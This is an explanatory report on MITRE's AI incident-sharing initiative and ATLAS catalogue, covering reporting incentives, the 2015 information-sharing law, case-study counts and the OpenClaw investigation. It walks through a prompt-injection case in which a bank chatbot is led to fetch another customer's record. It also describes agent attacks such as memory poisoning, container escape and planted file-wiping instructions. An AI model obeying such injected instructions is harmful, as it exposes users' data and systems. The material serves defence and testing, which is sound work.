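Technique numbers are especially suitable for anonymized reports because thousands of organizations can suffer the same technique. They also let an analyst connect incidents without knowing the victims. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains that CISA added ATT&CK to the questions on its own form in November 2026 because it expects to compare reports more easily and find links between incidents that seem unrelated. However, a receiver who learns only that someone used AML.T0051 knows that a prompt injection occurred but not how to stop it.

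MITRE can also make individual victims harder to identify by waiting until it has several similar incidents and describing them together, but attackers can keep using the technique in the meantime. For an attack in progress, MITRE could send out the technical warning immediately and withhold everything about the victim until later.

### Turning a report into a test, a detection rule and a fix

An organization that receives a report must be able to tell whether it has the same weakness, what an attack would look like in its logs, and which change would stop it. To do that, it needs the conditions for the attack (the kind of system, the attacker's access, and the relevant settings), an example of what the attacker sent, the actions the system took, and the defenses that failed. It should also know which parts of the report the victim confirmed and which are guesses.

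Suppose MITRE passes on the following details about the bank chatbot that revealed one customer's records to another. The attacker was logged in as an ordinary customer and typed a message disguised as a staff instruction. The chatbot then called its record-lookup tool with another customer's number, and the tool returned the record without checking who was logged in. The victim learned of the leak from a complaint.

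A hospital whose patient chatbot has a lookup tool can use this report even though the victim was a bank. Its engineers can start by creating two invented patients, A and B, in a copy of the system. They then log in as A, send the attacker's message and several variations, and check whether the chatbot ever returns B's record.

Engineers need to repeat the test because a language model may resist an attack many times before giving in, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 60 attempts, it falls to about 5%.

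Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has produced guidance and playbooks for tests like this, which imitate attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organizations' chatbots. The code lets the user choose which model to attack and is written for Ansible, a tool that automates tasks on computers. MITRE planned to release a first version publicly and connect it to Caldera, its software for simulating attackers. With such a playbook, the hospital would only have to adapt the messages and the check for B's record.

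Next comes the detection rule. A rule that searches for the attacker's phrases would be quick to write and easy to evade, since the next attacker can reword the message. The hospital can watch the tool call instead:

```text
alert if lookup.patient_id != session.patient_id
```

This rule raises an alarm whenever the chatbot looks up someone other than the person logged in, however the attacker phrased the request. It would need an exception for staff and parents who are allowed to see other people's records. The hospital can also run the rule over old logs to check whether an attack has already happened, and even an approximate date helps with that search.

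The fix is to make the lookup tool take the patient's number from the login session and ignore any number the model supplies, so the model can't choose the patient. Adding "never reveal other patients' records" to the system prompt would be easier but weaker, since the attack works by overriding instructions. After changing the tool, the engineers repeat the test and confirm that patients can still see their own records.

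If the report omitted the tool call, the hospital could test for the general problem but might focus on filtering messages and miss the faulty permission. It would then want to ask the victim a question, but only MITRE could pass it on without revealing either side's identity. MITRE's public descriptions don't mention such a service.

### What aviation offers people who report

MITRE's announcement compares the initiative to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), through which MITRE collects safety data to find hazards before they cause accidents. The announcement presents ASIAS as another example of MITRE's approach and doesn't claim that the initiative copies the program's design.

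The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines set up ASIAS in 2007. Airlines contribute flight data and safety reports, and MITRE analyzes the combined data as a neutral party, so an airline can learn that a certain approach to a runway causes problems without learning which competitor had them. MITRE proposed a similar arrangement for AI. But airlines supply much of their data routinely from every flight, while MITRE's AI channel relies on someone noticing an incident and deciding to report it.

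NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a better comparison for that decision. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used it since 1976 to report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA anonymizes the reports, then publishes many of them in an open database. Because NASA doesn't license or punish pilots, they can admit mistakes to it more comfortably than to the FAA.

People who report also get some legal protection. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using their reports in enforcement, except for accidents and criminal offenses. Under a separate FAA policy, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, if they meet conditions such as having a clean recent record.

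Like NASA's aviation reporting system, MITRE's channel has a neutral recipient, and MITRE promises to remove identities. It offers no immunity, and MITRE couldn't grant any, because it doesn't regulate banks or hospitals. The reward for reporting is possible membership in the trusted community. MITRE's reporters are also easier to identify than pilots, because fewer people fit the same description. "A pilot of a Boeing 737" describes thousands of people, so NASA can publish a good deal of detail before anyone recognizes the reporter.

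### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

The closest thing to legal protection in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. Lawyers often call the act CISA 2015, but it's separate from the agency CISA.

At the beginning of December 2026, the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

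They are impatient because the Act has lapsed twice and has since been renewed only for short periods. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), and it lapsed again for a few days. A law signed on 3 February renewed it until the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then extended it temporarily again, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

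The next extension may come the same way. On 3 December, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office had sent Congress requests for a stopgap bill lasting until 31 March. Such a bill would extend the Act only if Congress included the extension in it.

A longer renewal faces two obstacles. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put a renewal through 2035 and a definition of AI into its annual defense bill, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own defense bill by November. A July vote to start debate failed over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*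 (2026).

The date on which a company sends a report could therefore matter. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses* (2025), published after the first expiry, explained that the protections continue for information shared before a lapse but don't cover information shared during one. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the February law retroactively covered the earlier gap, but nobody sharing information in October 2025 could have counted on that.

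### Whether the Act covers a report to MITRE

The U.S. Code counts non-profit corporations as private entities, so by the statute's wording, MITRE's non-profit status is no obstacle. The Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets one non-federal organization share a "cyber threat indicator" with another without going through the government. *Protection from liability* (2024) bars lawsuits against private entities for sharing or receiving the indicator, provided they follow the Act. On this reading, the Act would protect the bank when it sends a qualifying report, MITRE when it passes the report on, and the private companies that receive it. A court could disagree, so a company's lawyers should check.

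The report's contents are a harder problem. The Act protects indicators, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits these to information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident. The attacker's message, the faulty lookup tool and the type of data stolen should all fit. Details about the bank's business might not, if nobody needs them to understand the attack. The Act may therefore protect some answers on MITRE's form but not others.

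MITRE also accepts reports of accidents, but the Act was written for attacks and weaknesses. A chatbot that quotes the wrong fare involves no attacker and defeats no security control, so the Act probably doesn't cover a report about it. A report about a bug that shows customers each other's balances could be covered, because the bug may count as a vulnerability even if nobody exploited it. The definition of a threat also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, which probably rules out a customer coaxing a chatbot into writing something rude.

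Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is there and that isn't directly related to the threat. The bank must therefore take customers' names out of the saved conversations before sending them to MITRE. The Act doesn't require anyone to remove the bank's name, so MITRE's promise of anonymity depends on its own agreement and procedures.

The Act can reinforce that agreement, however, because it requires recipients to obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on sharing or use. A bank could forbid recipients to forward its report or try to identify the victim. STIX lets the sender attach such conditions to an object, so they can travel with the data.

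The Act also creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning. Sharing an indicator doesn't entitle the sender to similar information in return, so a submitter couldn't use the Act to demand a place in MITRE's trusted community. The Act bars lawsuits only over the sharing, so the bank's customers could still sue over the leak itself. The NASA system offers more protection, since a pilot who reports a mistake can be spared a penalty for it.

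If a report reaches the government, the Act adds conditions on how the information must be sent and exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. CISA's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) covers sharing with federal agencies, which is different from sending a report to a private organization like MITRE. A company that wants the government's protections should send its report directly to an agency and not assume that MITRE will forward it.

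Three of the five participating banks are headquartered outside the United States. The Act may help them defend against a lawsuit in an American court, but it doesn't exempt them from British or Australian privacy law. They would need legal advice in their home countries before sending MITRE a conversation that contains a customer's data.

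## Whether members contribute incident data

No public source shows whether the organizations in MITRE's Secure AI project, or anyone else, have reported AI incidents through the portal. Searches of MITRE's publications and the press turn up no count of reports, submitters or data receivers. The numbers may still be substantial, and MITRE may be withholding them because it promised submitters confidentiality. But a total wouldn't identify anybody, and MITRE could publish one, as NASA does for the aviation safety reports it receives.

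### Figures that are easy to mistake for submissions

Several published numbers that could be mistaken for counts of incident reports measure other things. The "more than 15 companies" in MITRE's October 2024 announcement are collaborators on the Secure AI project. In their December 2024 slides, Liaghati and Baker counted over 150 organizations "engaged in ATLAS", meaning users of its public catalogue and tools. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* mentioned the incident-sharing site in 2025 and, in the next sentence, 32 case studies that MITRE had released. Those are public ATLAS entries, which MITRE can write from published research without receiving a confidential report.

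MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense asked for incident data before the site opened and again about three months after the launch, and it still asks on its project page. These requests suggest that MITRE wanted more reports than it had, but it would probably want more even if members were contributing many.

The accounts of progress since then do not include a count of incident reports. In May 2025, Sundar reported that 16 member organizations had supported the 2024 program. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The missing count is a reason to doubt that members contribute incident data, though legal caution could also explain it.

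### What MITRE credits to named members

In September 2024, Colter and colleagues described what five of the participants had contributed to the project.

| Participant | Contribution | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Material on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a certain record was in a model's training data | Existing research |
| Standard Chartered | Help in identifying how attackers could remove the safety training from a model whose weights they can change | A possible attack using known methods |
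| Verizon | The work of an X user, Pliny the Prompter, who posts ways to make new models ignore their restrictions | Public posts |
| HiddenLayer | Ransomware hidden inside ResNet18, an open-source image recognition model | A demonstration by its own researchers |
| Intel | The case for logging access to AI models and artifacts | A defense |

None of these is an incident in the participant's own systems. Standard Chartered, for example, helped describe what an attacker could do to an openly available model, but Colter and colleagues don't say that anyone had done it to the bank. The Booz Allen material includes a case in which researchers extracted over 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs, then used membership inference to separate real training data from text the model had made up. The case is useful in a catalogue of attacks, but anyone could have read about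 it without joining MITRE's project.

The list can't show that members withheld incidents, either. If Standard Chartered had reported an attack on one of its chatbots, MITRE couldn't have publicly thanked the bank without breaking its promise of anonymity. Public credit will therefore favor research, however many incidents members report.

Members' own announcements give little indication of whether they contribute incident data. In Security On Screen's *Cato Networks joins MITRE AI Incident Sharing Initiative*, Cato, a network security company, said it had joined the initiative, and Baker welcomed its "AI expertise". Neither mentioned an incident that Cato had reported or planned to report. The article also lists the other fifteen participants in Secure AI as collaborators on the incident-sharing initiative, though some may have joined Secure AI only to help with ATLAS.

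Security vendors such as Cato and CrowdStrike could be the best contributors, because they see attacks on many customers and reporting those attacks doesn't expose the vendors' own failures. But they would usually need the customer's permission. Some also sell information about attackers, so they have a reason not to give it to competitors for free.

### Who left and who joined

MITRE named sixteen participants in October 2024, and Cunningham and Dotter thanked sixteen in May 2026. Ten organizations are on both lists.

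| On both lists | 2024 only | 2026 only |
|---|---|---|
| AttackIQ, Booz Allen Hamilton, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Fujitsu, HCA Healthcare, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Standard Chartered, Verizon Business | BlueRock, Cato Networks, Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer, Intel | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens, Sopra Steria |

(Colter and colleagues listed only fifteen in September 2024, two days before the press release. The missing name is the Cloud Security Alliance.)

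Ten organizations evidently thought the project worth staying with. That is a good sign for Secure AI but little evidence about the portal, because members also got two years of improvements to ATLAS. The six missing names are just as ambiguous. A company may have paid for one phase of research and left when it ended. FS-ISAC and the Cloud Security Alliance are non-profits, and the Center's page for the first phase lists non-profits separately from the participants that provided funding, so Cunningham and Dotter may have been thanking only the funders.

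If FS-ISAC has left, it is probably the most serious loss for incident sharing because it passes warnings to a whole industry, while a bank that joins contributes only its own experience. HiddenLayer and Intel were also among the five participants that Colter and colleagues singled out for credit.

The number of member banks rose from three to five, and Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, also joined. Companies like these run AI-enabled systems for their own customers, so they are more likely than a research-minded security vendor to have an incident of their own to report, though they also have more to lose by admitting it.

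OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are on neither list. Microsoft comes closest to being an exception, since it develops AI models as well as selling other companies' models through its cloud. The others' absence matters because a developer can see the same attack tried against thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own case. Most of these developers can use the Frontier Model Forum's exchange instead. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, doesn't show how often information has been exchanged, so outsiders can't judge the developers' own channel any more easily than MITRE's.

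Taking part in the project doesn't show who has submitted reports, because any of the absent developers may have used the public form and any of the sixteen participants may not have.

### Why a company might keep an incident to itself

An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible company might not report, even if everyone would be better off if it did. Suppose that sixteen companies belong to a sharing community, and one of them suffers a new kind of prompt injection. Reporting it would cost the company $40,000:

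- $10,000 in staff time
- $10,000 for lawyers
- $20,000 for the risk of exposure, if there is a 2% chance that somebody identifies the company and it loses $1 million in business

The report lets each of the other fifteen members avoid $5,000 in losses on average, or 15 × $5,000 = $75,000 in total. Sending it costs the reporting company $40,000, so the community as a whole gains $35,000. A company that considers only its own finances would therefore not send the report.

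The problem remains even if all sixteen companies have such an incident every year. If everyone reports, each company spends $40,000 on reporting and receives warnings worth $75,000, so it gains $35,000. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gets the same warnings and spends nothing, which economists call free-riding. Withholding saves a company $40,000 whatever the others do, so all sixteen may withhold, and then nobody gains.

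In a 2003 paper, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn mathematically modeled whether firms share information about ordinary computer security. In the model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at lower cost. But without an added incentive, each firm refuses to share and tries to benefit from the others' security spending.

Even if MITRE hid the company's identity perfectly, removing the $20,000 risk of exposure, the company would still spend $20,000 in time and legal fees on the report and get nothing in return. A shorter form would save some of that time and probably help companies that already want to report, but it wouldn't give the others a reason to start.

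As an incentive, MITRE considers submitters for membership in the community that receives the data. In the example, this can be enough to motivate a first report, because a company outside the community that expects $75,000 worth of warnings in its first year will pay $40,000 to get in.

A second report would cost the company another $40,000 and gain it nothing, because it already receives the data. MITRE's announcement doesn't mention any duty to keep reporting. If all sixteen companies reported once and then stopped, the community would start its second year with only sixteen aging reports, and membership would be worth less to the next company considering it.

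A company may lose money even on its first report, because MITRE promises only to consider the submitter for membership. The company has to estimate its chance of admission, and at these prices it needs at least a 53% chance to break even. It also has to estimate how many useful reports membership would give it. If it expects only seven in the year, membership is worth $35,000 and submitting the report doesn't pay, even if admission is certain. This is a particular problem for a new exchange, which starts out empty and so offers its earliest submitters the least.

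Publishing a count would help with this if the count were high. A low count might discourage the next submitter, which could be a reason not to publish it. The most useful figure would be the number of organizations that have reported more than once, since the admission rule can't explain their later reports.

A company could also join more cheaply by reporting a successful red-team exercise, which MITRE accepts. It could spend perhaps $5,000 writing up an old test that would not embarrass anyone, and not disclose real attacks on its systems. The report might still be useful to others, but the community would learn less about what attackers do.

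MITRE could make reporting worthwhile for the sender by having receivers pay for reports. If each of the fifteen receivers paid $3,000, the sender would receive $45,000 and come out $5,000 ahead, and each receiver would still gain $2,000. The danger is that companies would split one incident into three reports or report trivial ones. MITRE could also require members to report regularly to stay in the initiative. But it can't distinguish a member that is hiding its incidents from one that hasn't had any, so it could wrongly expel a company that had a safe year.

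### When a report pays for itself

The example assumes that the sender gets nothing from its own report. This is often too pessimistic, because another member may already have faced the same attack. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone in the community has a fix that would save the sender $200,000. Reporting is then worth $50,000 to the sender, which is $10,000 more than it costs, so the sender will report even without a reward from MITRE.

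For that to happen, the sender has to receive the answer. In a sector center, an analyst can put two banks in touch by phone. Under MITRE's scheme, only MITRE could relay the answer, and if it doesn't, members lose what may be the best reason to report.

A company can also gain when its competitors become safer. If several banks' chatbots leak customer records, customers may stop trusting all of them, including the one at the bank that first noticed the attack. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose examined competition between firms in a 2005 paper, also a mathematical model of ordinary security. They found that sharing security information and investing in security technology reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more in more competitive industries and to larger firms. The result about competition is surprising, because close rivals might seem to have the least reason to help each other.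 It suggests that sharing could start with a group of large banks.

Finally, companies that deal with each other for years can punish free-riders. In the example, a company that withholds its report gains $75,000 in the first year instead of $35,000. If the others then stop sharing, it gains nothing in later years, and by the end of the third year it would have gained more by reporting (3 × $35,000 = $105,000). A company that expects to belong for several years should therefore share, as long as it believes the others will notice if it doesn't.

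Members of MITRE's scheme receive reports without names, so they cannot tell whether another member, such as Citigroup, has sent ten or none. This anonymity makes reporting safer, but it also shields free-riders from pressure by other members. MITRE knows who has reported and could act on the members' behalf, for instance by giving regular contributors earlier warnings, but it has not announced any such plan.

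Nobody has measured the amounts that determine which of these cases is closest to the truth. The two papers help identify which factors matter, but neither can be used to predict how many AI incidents banks or hospitals will report.

### How similar schemes have fared

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing is a cautionary example. It lets companies and government agencies exchange signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses, as STIX data. Once a participant has connected its systems, sending another indicator takes very little effort. Participants should therefore have less reason to hold back than they would in MITRE's initiative, where someone must investigate and write up each incident.

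In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security attributed the poor quality of the data in CISA's indicator-sharing service partly to the limited number of participants that shared indicators. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general found that use of the service had declined since 2020, in part because an important federal agency had stopped contributing, and that CISA had no outreach strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An outsider could have learned very little about where the service's data came from by reading a list of its participants, and the same caution applies to a list of MITRE's sixteen participants.

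A wider review, conducted jointly by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six federal departments, was more favorable about the cyber information sharing that Congress authorized in 2015. The law firm Wiley Rein titled its summary *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*. The reviewers were government auditors and presumably saw mostly the government's side of the exchange, so the finding is better evidence that agencies can share information than that companies will voluntarily report their failures.

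The sector centers, known as ISACs, are the usual example of success. *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda published in July 2026, calls them effective in finance, energy and healthcare because each combines clear rules, a reporting system, day-to-day coordination and contact with government in one trusted body. The agenda gives no data on how many members report or how many attacks the warnings prevented, but this combination is a reasonable explanation of why the centers last. A bank that pays dues to FS-ISAC can call its staff, which makes each report easier to send and more likely to get an answer. MITRE's announcement covers a form and a community of recipients, but no such day-to-day service.

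Evidence from the AI field also suggests that people send reports when they have a reason to. Huntr, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software, held more than 2,300 entries in July 2026, according to Bieringer and colleagues. The only collection in their comparison built on anonymous reports had 32. Researchers can earn money and credit for reporting flaws in someone else's product, while a company that reports its own incident gets neither and risks embarrassment.

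The comparison is crude. Huntr is a permanent business that collects flaws, which are more numerous than incidents, while the anonymous collection came from an academic survey. The comparison also can't show whether people report to Huntr because they are paid or because they are reporting someone else's mistake rather than their own. But it suggests that if MITRE has difficulty getting reports, the reason isn't that people in AI security dislike filling in forms.

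### What practitioners say about withholding

In March 2026 HiddenLayer, the former participant, published a survey of 250 IT and security leaders. According to the press release (HiddenLayer, 2026), 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, but 53% admitted that they had withheld breach reports for fear of a backlash. These answers fit the incentive problem well, because many leaders would accept a rule that binds everybody but don't want to be the first to report.

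HiddenLayer's survey is still weak evidence about contributions to MITRE's portal. The company sells protection for AI systems and benefits if the problem looks large. The release doesn't specify to whom respondents had failed to report breaches, and not telling customers about a breach is different from not submitting a voluntary report to MITRE. It also incorrectly gives 31% as "over a third" when reporting the share of organizations that didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. Those organizations couldn't have reported a breach to MITRE however strong the incentive.

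The anonymous collection of 32 entries comes from a 2024 paper on AI security incidents by Kathrin Grosse and co-authors, several of whom also worked on the taxonomy of Bieringer and colleagues. The collection is useful mainly as history, because it predates MITRE's portal and the widespread use of AI agents. Bieringer and colleagues cite it for real cases of attackers reverse-engineering companies' models. They also cite it for the point that reported incidents were of limited practical use because organizations had no guidance on how to describe them.

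Companies may not want to release the information a better form asks for, as early reviewers told Bieringer and colleagues. Another security team needs details about access to each part of the system, existing defenses and the exact model version, but these would also reveal a lot about the company to an attacker or competitor. Several experts promised to try the taxonomy on incidents inside their own organizations, but Bieringer and colleagues report only that no significant changes to it followed. The reviewers objected to Bieringer and colleagues' form, but MITRE's also asks about the affected system and the attack, so its submitters could easily have the same worry.

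First-hand accounts are scarce elsewhere too. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared the way people document AI incidents to practice in aviation and cybersecurity. In her abstract for the May workshop, which NIST published, she identified reliance on second-hand accounts of failures as one of the main weaknesses. She recommended both confidential submission systems and a federal database with mandatory disclosure. MITRE's portal provides only the first. The argument for mandatory disclosure is that a company can't free-ride if the law requires everyone to report, although such a law would need a way to find companies that don't.

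Companies may also worry that a voluntary report will have legal consequences. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which goes in several directions and is meant for learning, from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to an authority. It warns against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting obligations. For example, a bank might tell MITRE that it discovered a "serious incident" on 3 March. A regulator that later saw this wording could argue that the bank's deadline for notifying the authorities had started that day. A lawyer may conclude that it is safest not to report, particularly when the company has nothing to gain by doing so.

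*AI Security Priorities* brings many of these obstacles together. Its ranking draws on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society and on an expert workshop. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance among all the priorities, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Experts evidently still considered it unfinished business almost two years after MITRE's launch. The section on sharing credits the Frontier Model Forum with some coordination between companies but doesn't mention MITRE's portal. It names several things that could keep a company from taking part:

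- antitrust law, because competitors would be exchanging information
- liability for what the report reveals
- contracts that restrict what the company may disclose
- damage to its reputation or its competitive position
- free-riding by other members

MITRE's design mainly addresses the risk to a company's reputation. The 2015 Act can reduce some of the legal risk while it remains in force, but it doesn't release a company from its contracts. A bank that rents a model may have agreed to keep the supplier's technical details confidential, and those may be the details that other banks need. The bank would then need the supplier's permission to report an incident that makes the supplier look bad.

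The agenda argues that the main obstacle is a lack of institutions and technical systems, not a lack of awareness. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but MITRE's portal is a reason for caution. In 2024, MITRE set up an institution with a form, a database and a promise of anonymity. If nothing else had been missing, reports should have followed, but MITRE hasn't released the figures that would show whether they did, so the portal can't yet count as evidence for either side. The government is still at an earlier stage. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine what AI needs from information sharing and reporting, and to set up a community that exchanges lessons from incidents.

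Delay also makes reports less valuable, because according to the agenda, some AI vulnerabilities are likely to become irrelevant within months as models change. In the earlier example, suppose a report reaches the other fifteen companies so late that it is worth only $2,500 to each. Their combined gain of $37,500 is less than the $40,000 the report cost, so keeping quiet would be better for the community as well as for the company. MITRE therefore needs to pass reports on quickly.

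To reduce free-riding, the agenda suggests membership fees, agreed expectations about contributions, and reporting requirements that members must meet to keep their benefits. The reporting requirements would go further than MITRE's announced rule because they would also apply after a company had been admitted. They would work best if near misses and red-team exercises counted too, so that a member with no successful attacks to report could still meet them.

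## What the initiative has produced

The incident-sharing initiative has produced a submission site and a structured format for reports. The wider Secure AI project has also added dozens of entries to ATLAS. MITRE set up the site to help organizations defend themselves, but no public document credits a patch, a detection rule or any other defensive change to a confidential report.

Nothing in MITRE's own records indicates that any of the new ATLAS case studies began as confidential reports, even though one project is responsible for both the portal and the ATLAS entries.

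### Additions to ATLAS

Liaghati and Baker listed the 2024 additions by name, while Cunningham and Dotter gave rounded totals for the phase that ended in spring 2026.

| | 2024 | Phase closed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 11 | Over 45 |
| Mitigations | 5 | Over 10 |
| Case studies | 4 | Over 20 |
| Other outputs | Incident-sharing site, report format, ATLAS in STIX 2.1 | First Rapid Response Report, Knowledge Graph, easier public submissions, monthly updates, code for simulated attacks |

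(The 2024 list varies slightly. Colter and colleagues include guardrails for generative AI among the five mitigations, where Liaghati and Baker have the tracking of where a dataset came from.)

The two columns may overlap, because Cunningham and Dotter don't say when their count begins. The case study numbers suggest that it begins in 2025. ATLAS gained about 25 case studies between May 2025 and April 2026, which fits "20+". A count from the portal's opening would be about 35, which MITRE would more likely have rounded to 30.

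The 2024 entries show how MITRE turns a published attack into a catalogue entry. Many training datasets are lists of web links, and anyone who trains a model has to download the content again. Researchers showed that for ten popular datasets, enough of the linked domains had expired and were for sale that an attacker could buy them and substitute poisoned data. The research paper contained all the information MITRE needed to write this up as a case study and add techniques for acquiring domains and for eroding a dataset's integrity.

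The phase that ended in 2026 had four goals, which Sundar had set out a year earlier. Cunningham and Dotter report clear progress on two of them, expanding ATLAS and simulating attacks. They don't mention the third, a common platform for finding and verifying AI vulnerabilities. The fourth was faster incident sharing, but they don't mention the portal or give a number of reports. Their silence about the portal would be stronger evidence of failure if they had covered the other three goals.

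MITRE could have reported on the portal later, but several subsequent posts in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* are about other subjects. One covers Attack Flow, a tool that turns the evidence from an incident into a diagram of the attacker's steps. Others from 2026 cover Windows security logs and a set of standard security controls.

### Where the new case studies came from

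ATLAS held 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By July 2026, the numbering in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, had reached AML.CS0060. The numbering starts at zero, so there were at least 61 case studies, unless MITRE had withdrawn any. MITRE took almost five years to collect the first 33 and added at least 28 more in the next ten months.

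Bieringer and colleagues' figure of 31 is therefore out of date. The security company Trend Micro gave the same figure when it announced a case study that MITRE added in April 2025.

MITRE records whether each case study was an incident or an exercise and which public sources describe it. The table compares the 22 case studies that predate the portal with 34 of the at least 39 that followed (CS0022 to CS0042 and CS0047 to CS0059).

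| | Before the portal | After the portal opened |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies counted | 22 | 34 |
| Incidents | 6 (27%) | 10 (29%) |
| Exercises | 16 | 24 |
| No public source cited | 4 | 1 |
| Credited to a confidential report | 0 | 0 |

The share of real attacks in the public catalogue hardly changed after the portal opened. It should have risen if confidential reports had been feeding the catalogue, because organizations that suffer attacks would have been telling MITRE about them. Case studies without a public source, which are the most likely to contain something MITRE learned privately, became rarer. Before the portal, they included two exercises inside Microsoft and one by MITRE's own red team. The only one among the later 34 is a demonstration by iProov, which sells face verification. Its red team passed a phone's identity check using face-swapped images. MITRE names iProov as the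 source, so the company wasn't reporting anonymously.

Companies that make security products or AI made the ten real attacks public. The security companies Oligo, Sysdig, ReversingLabs, Norton, Cato and Koi reported six of them. Microsoft reported two, and Amazon and Anthropic one each. No bank or hospital reported any of the ten, even though the portal was meant to let such organizations warn each other. One security blog, Embrace the Red, supplied four of the 24 exercises.

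Five of the 34 case studies draw on published work by companies that have taken part in Secure AI: two from Cato, two from Microsoft, and one from HiddenLayer. Participants' research is therefore useful to ATLAS, but all five case studies have public sources, so the companies may not have used the portal.

MITRE credited one new case study in September 2025 to a user submission, which, judging by the dates, must be Norton's. In December 2022, researchers found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages. Attackers had apparently edited the logos by hand so that an image model wouldn't recognize the brand. The edits fooled that model, but other parts of the system still caught the pages. The portal was meant to collect near misses like this one, which only the system's operator could see. But the case study cites a published paper, so MITRE didn't need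 a confidential channel to learn of the attack. The case study also entered ATLAS almost three years after the event.

Researchers submit to the public catalogue rather than report confidentially because a public case study gives a security vendor publicity that a confidential report would not. Trend Micro, for example, announced that it was "thrilled" to have its study accepted and called it the first to involve both cloud and container infrastructure.

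The announcement is also a reason to read the "incident" and "exercise" labels carefully. Trend Micro described its case as a real-world data poisoning attack, but MITRE labels it an exercise and describes only what an attacker could have done. Trend Micro's researchers had found over 8,000 exposed stores of software packages, many of which let outsiders replace the AI models inside.

### The OpenClaw report

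Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI with helping to produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report but don't name the report. It is almost certainly the OpenClaw investigation that MITRE (2026) published on 9 February. MITRE called it the first in a broader series on AI agents. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) thanked the leader of the Secure AI project for contributing.

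OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and use through chat apps. It can read files, run commands and act without prior approval. The investigation covers four findings that researchers published over ten days.

| Date in 2026 | Finding | Found by | Days until MITRE's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels open to the internet, with passwords for other services inside | Jamieson O'Reilly | 15 |
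| 26 January | A malicious add-on in OpenClaw's public registry | Jamieson O'Reilly | 14 |
| 1 February | A link that takes over the user's computer with one click | DepthFirst | 8 |
| 3 February | A web page that plants lasting instructions in the assistant | HiddenLayer | 6 |

MITRE was even faster with the case studies, which it dates to 6 February, three days after HiddenLayer's finding. Its ordinary case studies usually take much longer. For example, in July 2025 someone planted instructions in Amazon's coding assistant to wipe users' files and cloud storage. The attempt failed because of a syntax error, and MITRE added the case study six and a half months later. The quickest case study among the ten real attacks took five weeks. It covered Anthropic's report that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's model.

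For each technique in the OpenClaw report, MITRE describes the weakness in OpenClaw and usually suggests a mitigation, such as restricting which tools the agent can use after it has read untrusted text, or requiring a person's approval before it deletes anything. MITRE hadn't yet found a mitigation for three techniques: malicious links, escaping from the agent's container onto the host computer, and changing the agent's own settings.

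Some of MITRE's claims go beyond its evidence. It wrote that it had analyzed "critical incidents", but labels all four cases as exercises. Sundar wrote that the team had deduced which techniques "adversaries rely on". Four demonstrations, two by the same person, can show which attacks work but not which ones adversaries prefer. MITRE also reported seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw without marking which ones they were. Several of the techniques in its table, including changing an agent's settings and poisoning its memory, had been in ATLAS since September 2025, when MITRE developed them with the security company Zenity.

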